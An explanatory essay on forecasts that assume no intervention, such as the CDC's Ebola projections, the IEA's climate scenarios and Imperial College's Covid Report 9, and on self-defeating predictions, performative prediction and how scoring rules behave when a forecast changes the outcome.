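# Forecasts that assume no intervention and are used to argue for intervention

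## What does it mean for a forecast to assume no intervention?

A no-intervention forecast describes what will happen if nobody adopts a new policy or makes any other deliberate response. Health agencies, budget offices, climate researchers and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) publish such forecasts, many of them in the hope that somebody will respond. If somebody does, the outcome changes and the forecast looks wrong. If the forecaster includes the expected response in the forecast, the danger looks smaller and the case for responding looks weaker.

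The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is an unusually clear example. On 26 September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), which fitted a spreadsheet model to case counts from Liberia and Sierra Leone up to late August and ran it forward. It estimated that, without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. Compounding accounts for most of this increase. The model gave about 8,000 cases by 30 September, with the count doubling roughly every 20 days. If cases double every 18 to 20 days, 8,000 cases become between 390,000 and 600,000 in the sixteen weeks to 20 January.

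CDC wanted to prevent the outcome it had forecast. Its *Questions and Answers* (2014), a companion to the report, called the estimates "a warning and a call to action" and listed what had to happen quickly to stop them from coming true. The US government and international organisations had by then promised help, so Meltzer and colleagues did not expect the 1.4 million figure they published. They wrote in the same report that the higher projections would "become very unlikely" as the promised measures took hold.

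### Warnings, forecasts and sets of forecasts

The 1.4 million figure is a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. Once people act, it does not predict what follows.

An all-things-considered forecast is a prediction of what will happen, taking likely policy responses into account. It is the number the forecaster would bet on. Meltzer and colleagues came close to giving one with their "very unlikely", but even that sentence depends on governments keeping their promises, and they gave no figure for the number of cases they expected.

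A policy-conditional forecast is a set of forecasts of the same outcome, one for each policy that governments might adopt. A warning that assumes no intervention is the no-action forecast from such a set, published on its own. In one of the Ebola scenarios, 70% of patients are in treatment units, or in homes and community settings where they are less likely to infect others, by late December, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January. In another, health workers take 90 days to raise the share of patients in treatment units from 10% to 70%, and only the starting date varies. Starting on 23 September gives a peak of 1,335 new cases a day, and starting on 23 October gives a peak of 4,178. Starting on 22 November gives 10,184 new cases a day on 20 January, when the run ends. An official deciding how fast to build treatment units can use these three numbers directly.

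The terms modellers use don't always show whether a number depends on assumptions about intervention. In a diagram of Covid modelling, Ray (2021) reserves "forecast" for estimates that start from current data on interventions and the state of the epidemic, and uses "projection" for those that depend on assumptions about future interventions, vaccination campaigns and new strains. Meltzer and colleagues use "estimate", "projection" and "predicted number" more or less interchangeably. Journalists also have to fit the number into a headline, which may leave out the condition. Science News' *More than 1 million Ebola cases may hit West Africa by January* (2014) states the condition in the body of the article ("if the epidemic continues unabated") but not in the title, which is the part most people see.

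### Four meanings of "no intervention"

Keeping the condition attached is only half the job, because "no intervention" has at least four meanings in common use.

The most sweeping assumption is no policy at all, as if governments had never adopted the policies they now have. Climate researchers long used baselines of this type for comparison, among them RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario that many readers later took for the expected future. A world without climate policy is no longer an option, however. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the newest scenarios for coordinated climate-model runs drop the no-policy baseline. They start from present policies and then freeze, strengthen or weaken them.

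More often the phrase means no policy beyond present law. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes an influential yearly outlook on the world's energy system, has a Current Policies Scenario of this kind. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) specifies that energy policy does not change beyond what was firmly in place in August 2026. This assumption is not neutral, because governments always have plans under way and the forecaster has to decide how to treat them. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, points out that the scenario in effect assumes that governments around the world abandon all their plans.

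Present law is also less definite than it sounds. IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives the example of Japan's fuel-efficiency standards, under which new cars should use about 4 litres per 100 km in 2030, down from 5 in 2016. The existing policy could be the 4-litre standard or the practice of tightening it. The Current Policies Scenario holds new cars at 4 litres after 2030, while the agency's Stated Policies Scenario assumes that they keep improving, to about 3 litres in 2050. The agency also warns against calling the Current Policies Scenario "business as usual", because where new technologies are already spreading fast, the scenario assumes that they will spread more slowly.

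A looser reading allows everything that governments have announced, but nothing further. Announcements range from detailed bills to promises made at summits, so this reading also has more than one version. The Stated Policies Scenario includes concrete proposals and official strategy documents but does not assume that governments reach their aspirational goals. The Announced Pledges Scenario, which the IEA left out of its 2026 outlook, assumes that they meet every target in full and on time.

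Estimates of global warming vary with what "no intervention" is taken to mean. Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways* (2026) estimates warming by 2100 under several assumptions about what governments will do. KidzSearch's *Greenhouse gas emission scenarios 01* gives an older range for a world with no climate policy, based on Climate Action Tracker's data.

| What the forecaster assumes about governments | Warming by 2100 | Source |
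|---|---|---|
| They have no climate policies at all | 4.1–4.8°C (older estimate) | KidzSearch |
| They keep the policies now in place | 2.7°C | Climate Action Tracker |
| They meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | Climate Action Tracker |
| They also meet binding long-term targets | 2.1°C | Climate Action Tracker |
| They meet every net-zero target they have announced | 1.9°C | Climate Action Tracker |

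The same team, using the same physics, forecasts both 2.7°C and 1.9°C of warming. The 0.8°C difference comes from assumptions about which promises governments will keep. Even forecasts based on existing policy differ depending on which of the IEA's two readings of that policy they use. Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) lists 2.9°C for the Current Policies Scenario and 2.5°C for the Stated Policies Scenario.

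None of these is an all-things-considered forecast, and the IEA says explicitly that none of its scenarios is a forecast. Some groups do try to predict policy itself. Rhodium Group's *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2025* (2025) uses evidence on what has driven each country's policies to project how they will probably evolve, "absent a major acceleration from current trajectories". Skeptical Science gives Rhodium's central estimate as 2.8°C. The Inevitable Policy Response, a consortium of climate policy experts, expects such an acceleration. According to Energy Monitor's *World on track to meet well below 2C Paris Agreement climate target*, its forecast has warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C around 2050 and then decline. These two forecasts both include future policy, yet they differ by about a degree, which is more than the spread among Climate Action Tracker's figures. A forecast that includes the likely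 response predicts what will happen, but it depends on the forecaster's view of politics.

The forecasts described so far hold only government policy fixed. A forecaster can also assume that firms and private people don't react to what is happening. The IEA doesn't assume this, and its Current Policies Scenario includes consumers' turn towards electric cars and rooftop solar during the energy shock of 2026. Epidemic models often do, and it changes their results enormously. *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* describes a model in which people cut their contacts as the disease spreads. Removing that response more than quadrupled the projected path of new cases by day 41, while doubling it cut cumulative cases by half.

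The best-known forecast of the Covid-19 pandemic has this ambiguity. In March 2020 modellers at Imperial College London estimated that with no mitigating measures the virus could kill more than half a million people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States (Oman Observer, *Sobering COVID-19 study prompted UK to toughen approach*). In the study, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) also called it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour a good deal without government orders. So the team did not expect half a million deaths in Britain if the government did nothing.

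Working out what a government's measures achieved requires separating their effect from that of voluntary behaviour change. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change*, an analysis of 13 European countries in spring 2020, estimates that government closures lowered the rate of change of deaths by about 14 percentage points and voluntary behaviour change lowered it by about 9. A comparison that assumes people would not have changed their behaviour on their own would attribute both effects to the closures. *The relative power of individual distancing efforts and public policies* separates them by computing deaths under three scenarios: with the actual lockdown, with people behaving as they did before the epidemic, and with people protecting themselves but no lockdown.

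The Ebola warning belongs with the frozen-behaviour forecasts, since its condition ruled out "changes in community behavior" as well as additional interventions. It did not rule out the interventions already running, and the model included about 670 hospital beds in use each day by the end of September. A few months later, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) described the agency's own figures as what could happen "if nothing were done to slow the spread of Ebola", which is a harsher condition.

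### What a single number hides

Suppose now that the condition is perfectly clear. There is one possible response, a law, and the only question is whether the legislature will pass it. The all-things-considered forecast then follows from the law of total probability, which weights the risk in each case by the chance that the case arises:

P(harm) = P(act) × P(harm if act) + P(no act) × P(harm if no act)

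Say the harm is 30% likely without the law and 5% likely with it, and the law is 80% likely to pass. Then

P(harm) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10

and the all-things-considered forecast is 10%. More than half of that, 6 points out of the 10, comes from the one case in five where the law fails.

The case for the law rests on how much it would reduce the risk. Armstrong argues in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making* that decision-makers need one forecast for taking no action and another for the intervention. Here those forecasts are 30% and 5%. If they differ only because of the law, it reduces the risk by 25 percentage points, and that reduction is the benefit to weigh against the law's cost.

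Nobody can work out from the 10% forecast alone that the law would cut the risk by 25 points. The forecast would also be 10% if the law were useless and the risk were 10% with or without it, or if the law cut the risk from 50% to nothing and was 80% likely to pass. The forecast also changes with the law's chance of passing, which has no bearing on how much good the law would do. It would be a little over 6% if the law were 95% likely to pass and 30% if it had no chance, so supporters have a smaller risk to cite when the law is more likely to pass.

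This can also make forecasters appear to disagree when they don't. Two forecasters might accept every figure in the example, but one might report 30% because they take "the risk" to mean the risk without the law, while the other reports 10%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on forecasting, suggests that part of the very wide spread in estimates of AI risk arises this way, because some people silently assume strict regulation and heavy spending on safety and others do not. It is hard to say how large a part while those assumptions are unstated.

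A forecaster who may give only one number therefore has a problem. Suppose the forecaster answers 30%. The law will probably pass, and the harm will probably not occur. People who took the 30% as a prediction will then consider the forecaster an alarmist, or an example of what Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they foresee.

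Suppose the forecaster instead answers with the risk they believe, 10%. A legislator who mistakes this for the risk without the law, and hears that the law would lower the risk to 5%, will think the law reduces it by 5 points, a fifth of the real effect. The essay describes climate scientists in the same position, who worry that predictions that account for society's response will defuse the concern that drives the response. The 10% also may not be a fixed point, meaning a published forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. If the reassuring figure cuts the law's chance of passing from 80% to 40%, the risk rises from 10% to 20%.

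## Can a published forecast be accurate if people act on it?

If publishing a forecast of 10% makes the law less likely to pass, the risk can rise to 20%. The forecaster could publish 20% instead, but that might worry legislators into passing the law, and the risk would fall again. It isn't obvious that any number would still be accurate after it was published.

The problem is much older than economics. In the Bible, the prophet Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, its inhabitants repent, and the city survives. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore 2026), an essay on predictions in finance and politics, treats the story as the original self-negating prediction. Jonah gave no condition under which the city would be spared, so his prediction was false, although it worked as a warning.

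In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used this problem to argue against economic forecasting. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on the subject, he argued that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Morgenstern thought this distinguished forecasts of society from forecasts of nature, and concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts.

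The sociologist Robert Merton made the opposite case famous in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where he imagined a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and withdraw their money. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit. Merton mentioned self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, where he used the name "suicidal prophecy" and referred readers to his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of action.

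### Smooth responses and sudden ones

Two papers from 1954 showed that Morgenstern had overstated his case. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied price forecasts. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. All three asked whether a forecaster who could predict an outcome correctly in private could also publish a forecast that would still be correct after people reacted to it.

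Their answer depends on the response function. If the forecaster publishes a probability p, people react, and the true probability becomes R(p). The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point. For a single probability, the proof that such a point exists is short:

1. Take the gap between the true probability and the published one, R(p) − p. If the forecaster publishes 0, the gap cannot be negative, because no probability is below 0.
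2. If the forecaster publishes 1, the gap cannot be positive, because no probability is above 1.
3. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap has no jumps either. It cannot get from one side of zero to the other without equalling zero somewhere, and at that point the published forecast is accurate.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends the argument to many quantities at once.

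The example of the law shows what such a forecast looks like. The harm is 30% likely without the law and 5% likely with it, so if a(p) is the chance that the government acts after seeing the forecast p,

R(p) = 0.30 − 0.25 × a(p)

Suppose the government ignores any forecast up to 10%, always acts on a forecast of 30% or more, and becomes steadily more likely to act in between. Between those two figures a(p) = (p − 0.10) / 0.20, which gives

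R(p) = 0.30 − 1.25 × (p − 0.10) = 0.425 − 1.25p

Setting this equal to p gives 2.25p = 0.425, so the accurate forecast is about 19%. When the forecaster publishes it, the government has a 44% chance of acting, and the risk is 0.44 × 5% + 0.56 × 30%, or about 19%.

| Published forecast | Chance that the government acts | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 15% | 25% | 24% |
| 19% | 44% | 19% |
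| 25% | 75% | 11% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% |

Now suppose the government acts if and only if the published figure is 20% or more. Any forecast below 20% leaves the risk at 30%, and any forecast of 20% or more lowers it to 5%. No published figure is accurate, because the response function jumps at 20% from above the published figure to below it, without ever equaling it.

People disagree about how often the 1954 result applies. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think it rarely does, because continuous responses conflict with what we know about society. Legislatures, for example, vote yes or no. A reader commenting on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* takes the other side. The reader grants that a friend who wants to thwart your prediction of their half-marathon time can make an accurate prediction impossible, but says that forecasting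 degrees of warming is very different.

I would put more weight on what the forecaster knows.

Suppose ministers do have a trigger, but the forecaster knows only that it lies between 10% and 30%, with every value equally likely. From the forecaster's position, the chance of action then rises evenly from 0 at a forecast of 10% to 1 at 30%, as in the table, so 19% is again the accurate forecast. A trigger rules out an accurate forecast only if the forecaster knows exactly where it is. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) also averages over whatever the forecaster doesn't know.

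*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who can randomise can always be right on average, however abruptly people respond to the forecast. For example, there might be many governments that each act only if the forecast risk of harm is at least 20%. The forecaster tells a random 60% of them that the risk is just under 20%, and tells the rest that it is 20%. The first group does nothing and faces a 30% risk, while the second acts and faces a 5% risk. Overall, harm occurs in 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20% of cases, as forecast, but every government received a figure that was wrong for it.

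Finding the accurate forecast is also harder than proving that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) nevertheless maintains that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct alternative. For a disaster that has never happened, the lack of information seems a more serious obstacle than the possibility that no accurate forecast exists, because there are no past responses from which to estimate the response function.

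### The accurate forecast can be the worse one to publish

Suppose the forecaster knows the response function and publishes 19%. The risk is then 19%, so the forecast is accurate. If the forecaster had published 30% instead, the government would certainly have acted and the risk would have been 5%. That forecast would have been wrong by 25 percentage points, but the risk would have been almost three-quarters lower than under the accurate forecast.

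This is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks a forecaster's only duty is to be accurate. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a potentially "paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions that influence outcomes. The 1954 theorem guarantees that some forecast comes true, but not that the outcome it predicts is desirable.

The example doesn't show that forecasters should exaggerate, because 30% is the correct risk without the law. The figure misleads only people who take it as a prediction. Publishing it is an improvement only if the law is worth having. The calculation also assumes that the government will keep responding to forecasts in the same way, but it may stop responding if it has seen several forecasts of 30% and the event never happened.

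There is a further difficulty when more than one forecast would be accurate. This cannot happen if a higher published risk always makes the harm less likely, because R(p) then falls as p rises and can equal p only once. It can happen where fear feeds the harm. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with the response function

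R(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts would be accurate if the newspaper published it. Most readers would leave their money in the bank if they saw 10% and take it out if they saw 90%. The newspaper couldn't decide which figure to print by learning more about the bank's finances, because all three are consistent with the same finances. It also chooses how likely the bank is to fail when it chooses which of the three to print.

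Warnings of disaster can also be self-fulfilling. Merton describes two nations that believe war between them is inevitable, arm themselves against each other, and so help cause it. A forecast of war might frighten governments into negotiating or into arming, and the forecaster would need to know which before treating a high probability as the cautious estimate.

### What happens when forecasters learn from their results

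The same problem arises in machine learning when a deployed model's predictions change the behaviour that produced its training data. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for such cases, which they called performative prediction.

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model. In the example of the law, this would mean publishing whatever the risk turned out to be last time. Suppose the danger returns every year, each year needs a new law, and the forecaster can measure the true risk afterwards. A forecast of 30% leads the government to act, and the risk is 5%. The next year's forecast is therefore 5%, so the government does nothing and the risk is 30%. The forecasts keep alternating between 30% and 5%, each wrong by 25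 points, and never reach the accurate 19%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem from the 2020 paper that guarantees the forecasts will converge if the response to them is weak enough. For a single probability and squared errors, the true risk must move by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast. In the example, it moves by 1.25 points. If the government's chance of acting rose more gently, from 0% at a published forecast of 0% to 100% at a forecast of 50%, the forecasts would run 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, settling at 20%.

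The forecast at which retraining settles is called stable.

A stable forecast fits the data that arise after its publication better than any other forecast would fit those data. An optimal forecast has the smallest expected error when each possible forecast is judged against the outcomes that would follow its own publication. The two are the same if forecasts don't affect outcomes, but they can differ greatly if forecasts do.

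The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows how. It is the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Its expected value is

(p − R(p))² + R(p) × (1 − R(p))

The first term measures how wrong the published probability is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. For the stable forecast of 19%, the first term is zero, so the expected score of about 0.153 comes entirely from the second. A forecast of 30% makes the government act, which leaves a 5% risk. The first term is then 0.0625 and the second 0.0475, for a total of 0.110. No other forecast has a lower expected score in this example. A forecaster who wants the best score would therefore publish 30%, knowing that the true risk will be 5%.

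Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting the world as it is) from steering (pushing it towards a state that is easier to predict). Steering happens to reduce the harm here, but it need not do so in other cases. For the bank, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the newspaper has no reason, based on the score alone, to prefer the forecast under which the bank will probably survive.

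Stable forecasts can do very badly by the same measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which they can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Perdomo constructs another case, in which a randomised forecast stays near 50% and passes demanding tests of accuracy, yet has an expected squared error of about 0.25. Publishing either 0% or 100% would have cut the error to 0.01, because people's reactions would have made the prediction nearly true.

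Forecasters normally rely on strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which an expert gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that without this assumption, every strictly proper rule fails in some cases, even where there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

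Oesterheld and colleagues found that when a question has two possible outcomes and the forecast has only limited influence, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring report as close to accurate as one likes. But these rules reward precision very unevenly. One might pay an expert millions of dollars for precision near one probability and a few cents near another. No proper scoring rule can achieve this closeness when there are three or more outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes and the ordinary quadratic score, the best-scoring report was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities.

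They also suggest changing what the forecaster optimises. The forecaster adjusts the report while treating the probability of the outcome as given, and repeats this after each reaction. Under suitable conditions, this process leads to accurate forecasts. It also removes the forecaster's incentive to manipulate the outcome by picking one fixed point over another. The starting point determines which one emerges, so the forecast for a bank might still end up at 90%.

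### Publishing a forecast for each response

A simpler remedy is for the forecaster to replace the single number with a policy-conditional forecast, such as 30% without the law and 5% with it. Both figures will remain correct however the government reacts, because the reaction only determines which of them applies.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyzes a simplified epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and many cases occur exactly when there is no distancing, so no single probability is accurate. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few cases with it is accurate, and policymakers can use it to decide whether to impose distancing.

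A conditional forecast can stay accurate after publication if it affects the outcome only through the policy named in its condition. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when one knows only which things influence which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this requirement is met. Real audiences often respond in other ways. Suppose that people who read "30% without the law" take their own precautions, which would lower the risk to 20% even if the law did not pass. The 30% forecast is then wrong about what happens without the law because people acted on it, as can also happen with an unconditional forecast.

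The forecaster can make the forecast conditional on people's precautions as well as on policy, publishing one risk for no law and no precautions, another for no law and some precautions, and so on. Two policies and three levels of precaution would require six forecasts. Alternatively, the forecaster can look for a fixed point within each policy, such as a no-law figure that remains accurate after the public has read it. This requires knowing how people would respond to different published figures, which the conditional forecast was supposed to make unnecessary.

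Private information causes a subtler failure. Suppose ministers have intelligence that the forecaster lacks, and would normally pass the law only when it points to serious danger. A frightening forecast leads them to pass it in mild cases as well. Harm then becomes rarer among the cases in which the law passes because the forecast has added milder cases to that group, even though the law works no better than before.

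Conditional forecasts don't solve the problem of incentives either. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to reward a correct conditional forecast, because the forecast influences which policy a government adopts, and only the figure for that policy can be scored. They mention another approach, from Covid forecasting, of predicting only a short way ahead, before new health measures can change the numbers. That protects accuracy well, but a government deciding whether to build hospitals needs to look further ahead.

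### Little credit for disasters that don't happen

All of this takes the government's willingness to act as given, but the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that politics makes it too low. *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), an extract from his paper on pandemic preparation, defines the paradox: the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. For example, people blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg but would hardly have praised him for steering around it.

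Tabarrok encountered the paradox when a critic responding to the paper cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. The disaster didn't happen partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to reduce the substances that destroy ozone. Politicians who expect successful prevention to be dismissed like this have more to gain from managing emergencies than from preventing them. Tabarrok sees the same attitude in Britain's pandemic plans. The country's official Covid inquiry found that they had focused on coping with a disease's impact instead of preventing its spread. Matt Hancock, the former health secretary, told the inquiry that Britain had "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic".

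The plans are consistent with Tabarrok's explanation but don't establish it, since planners might have believed that they couldn't stop a pandemic. Voters may also have a reasonable excuse for their ingratitude. Of every 100 governments that pass the law in the example, 95 see no disaster, but 70 would have seen none anyway. Even voters who accept both risk figures should put the chance that the law prevented a disaster at only 25 in 95, or about one in four.

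Levmore calls Tabarrok's argument plausible but doubts that politicians always do too little. They have a strong reason to prepare, because a disaster they failed to prepare for can end their careers. People may also value the precaution itself, as when a student who studies hard after a teacher's warning passes the exam and thanks the teacher. Where politicians do spend too little, Levmore suggests borrowing the money for precautions and having later beneficiaries repay it, as tolls can pay for a bridge over its lifetime. That would lower the present cost of acting but wouldn't give the politicians who acted any more credit.

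Tabarrok's argument also affects what a forecaster has reason to publish. Suppose that politicians, expecting little credit, start to respond only when the published risk reaches 20% and are certain to act only when it reaches 40%. The accurate forecast rises from 19% to about 24%, because the government is now less likely to act. Publishing the no-law risk of 30% leads to action only half the time and leaves a true risk of 17.5%. To guarantee action, the forecaster would have to publish 40%, which is higher than the no-law risk.

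## How can a warning be judged after people have acted on it?

Politicians who prevent a disaster get little credit, and the people who warned of it may get blamed because what they described never happened. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argues that forecasters partly deserve the blame. Its examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster, and the year 2000 computer problem. Schubert argues that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it. The forecasts left that work out, as if people would sleepwalk into the disaster.

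Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. The other is that people slide between predictions and warnings. Some failed predictions look much better when read as warnings.

Schubert also sees why someone who wants action might prefer a prediction to a warning. Everyone knows that somebody will act, so a warning about what will happen if nobody does may not frighten anyone. A high probability of disaster that already accounts for all likely efforts is more alarming. This is plausible, but Schubert gives no evidence that audiences respond this way.

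Schubert wrote the post for people who worry about threats to humanity's survival. He thought they might be too pessimistic, though they might also have overcorrected. He warned them against relaxing in either case, because the stakes are enormous and optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating too.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War and failed, and that the Titanic's crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that he had never claimed people always act, only that forecasters expect inaction more often than it occurs. He later said sleepwalking is more likely when the disaster arrives too fast, is hard to observe or doesn't seem urgent to voters, when countries are in conflict or leave the work to each other, or when the problem is technically harder than it looked. He guessed that forecasters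 don't distinguish enough between these cases and easier ones.

Another reader cited the cartoonist Scott Adams, who holds that humanity always avoids a slow disaster it can see coming. A commenter on Adams's blog had offered the collapse of major fisheries, the Second World War and the genocide of Native Americans as counterexamples. The commenter added that later generations take such losses lightly because they never knew what was there before.

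Trading examples doesn't settle the question. One of Schubert's readers suggested collecting a representative sample of warnings and seeing how they turned out, but thought this would be hard. Nobody keeps a register of warnings, and people remember the ones that came true horribly or failed embarrassingly. Even with a register, somebody would have to separate the disasters that people averted from those that would never have happened anyway.

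### When no disaster happens

In the earlier example, the forecaster thinks the law would cut the risk of harm from 30% to 5%, while a sceptic thinks the risk is 5% with or without it. If the legislature passes the law and no harm occurs, that outcome is not evidence for either view over the other, because both gave it a probability of 95%.

If the law had not passed, the forecaster would have given a 70% chance of no harm and the sceptic 95%. The absence of harm would then have favoured the sceptic by about 1.4 to 1, and harm would have favoured the forecaster by 6 to 1. We can use the outcome to judge between them only if nobody acts, which is what the warning is meant to prevent.

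*What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a critique of pandemic policy, complains that epidemic modellers projected what would happen without the policies but typically not what would happen with them. It argues that the projections became "non-falsifiable" once governments adopted the policies.

Once people have acted on a warning, the final outcome alone can't show whether the forecast was right, but other evidence may help. Some of the forecast may cover dates before the response starts, and that part can be compared with what happened. Modellers can also rerun the model with the policies that governments adopted, and researchers can look at places that did less. The Ebola projection can be partly checked in each of these ways.

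### Ebola

On the day CDC released its no-intervention forecast, its director, Thomas Frieden, was optimistic that the worst case would not come true, according to International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014). CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) later compared the agency's projections with reported cases. The table combines that comparison with two earlier checks by Meltzer and colleagues and one from Washington and Meltzer's *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015).

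| Country and date in 2014 | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| Liberia, 31 October | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The model's projections for September, before most of the international help arrived, are within 9% of the reported counts, so the model described the epidemic's early growth well. But they extend only 11 to 16 days past the last data used to fit it, while the figure of 1.4 million was a projection almost five months ahead. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, because people could change how they treated the sick or buried the dead.

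The same model, assuming no intervention, produced the projections for both Liberia and Sierra Leone. By late December the projection for Liberia was 28 times too high, while the one for Sierra Leone was about 19% too low, even though the country had received help by then. Liberia accounted for nearly all of the projected total because its cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days, compared with every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. Dismissing the whole warning as exaggerated doesn't explain why Sierra Leone did worse than the no-intervention forecast.

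Washington and Meltzer tried to work out how much of Liberia's gap came from isolating patients. The model matched Liberia's reported cases best with 20% of patients in treatment units, 35% in community care centres or similar settings, and 45% at home without effective isolation. They then moved all the isolated patients in the model into the home group from 23 September, which added 9,097 cases by the end of October.

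Adding this to the 6,218 cases in the fitted run gives about 15,300, some 7,700 fewer than the original 23,000. The total is lower even though the rerun had no patients in isolation and the original projection had about 18% in some form of it. This must be partly because growth had slowed before 23 September. According to CDC, weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September.

This method is also somewhat circular. Nobody had counted how many patients were in each setting, so Washington and Meltzer adjusted the percentages until the modelled curve matched the real one. If Liberians had slowed the epidemic by keeping away from sick neighbours, this would have appeared in the model as more isolation. The community category includes safe burials and reduced contact with patients, so the 9,097 cases reflect both official measures and people's own precautions. *Ebola cases and health system demand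 in Liberia* describes a model from the same period that let hospitalisation, infections among health workers and burial practices change over time. That makes it easier to ask which of these changes mattered, provided somebody has measured them.

### Report 9

In March 2020, Imperial College published Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). It is remembered for its forecast of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain with no intervention, but it also forecast deaths under two kinds of policy, mitigation and suppression.

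Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it. Patients would isolate, their households would quarantine and people over 70 would reduce their contacts. That would halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Britain, but peak demand for intensive care would still be eight times what hospitals could supply. Suppression meant cutting contacts across the whole population until cases fell. Projected British deaths under suppression ranged from 5,600 to 120,000 over two years, depending on how fast the virus spread, which measures the government used and how early it started them.

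The figure of 510,000 deaths needs very little modelling. The study projected that the virus would infect 81% of the population and kill 0.9% of those infected, which comes to just under half a million deaths in a country of 65 million. Researchers could check the fatality rate later, whatever the government did. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told Britain's Covid inquiry that halving the fatality rate would halve the deaths, and that patients would have overwhelmed hospitals under mitigation even at a rate of 0.3%.

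The study's early growth rate also fits later data. In its fastest-spreading scenario, the epidemic doubled every 3.8 days. English hospital data for 16 to 22 March later gave 3.7 days, which reflects the spread before the main restrictions because patients reach hospital about nine days after infection. A longer run of data gave 4.2 days. But the modellers badly underestimated how far the epidemic had already progressed. The national case list of 11 March had 16 hospital patients who had not caught the virus abroad, and by 21 March hospitals reported 2,156 Covid patients. Ferguson estimates that the early surveillance missed more than 90% of hospital cases and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than the data indicated.

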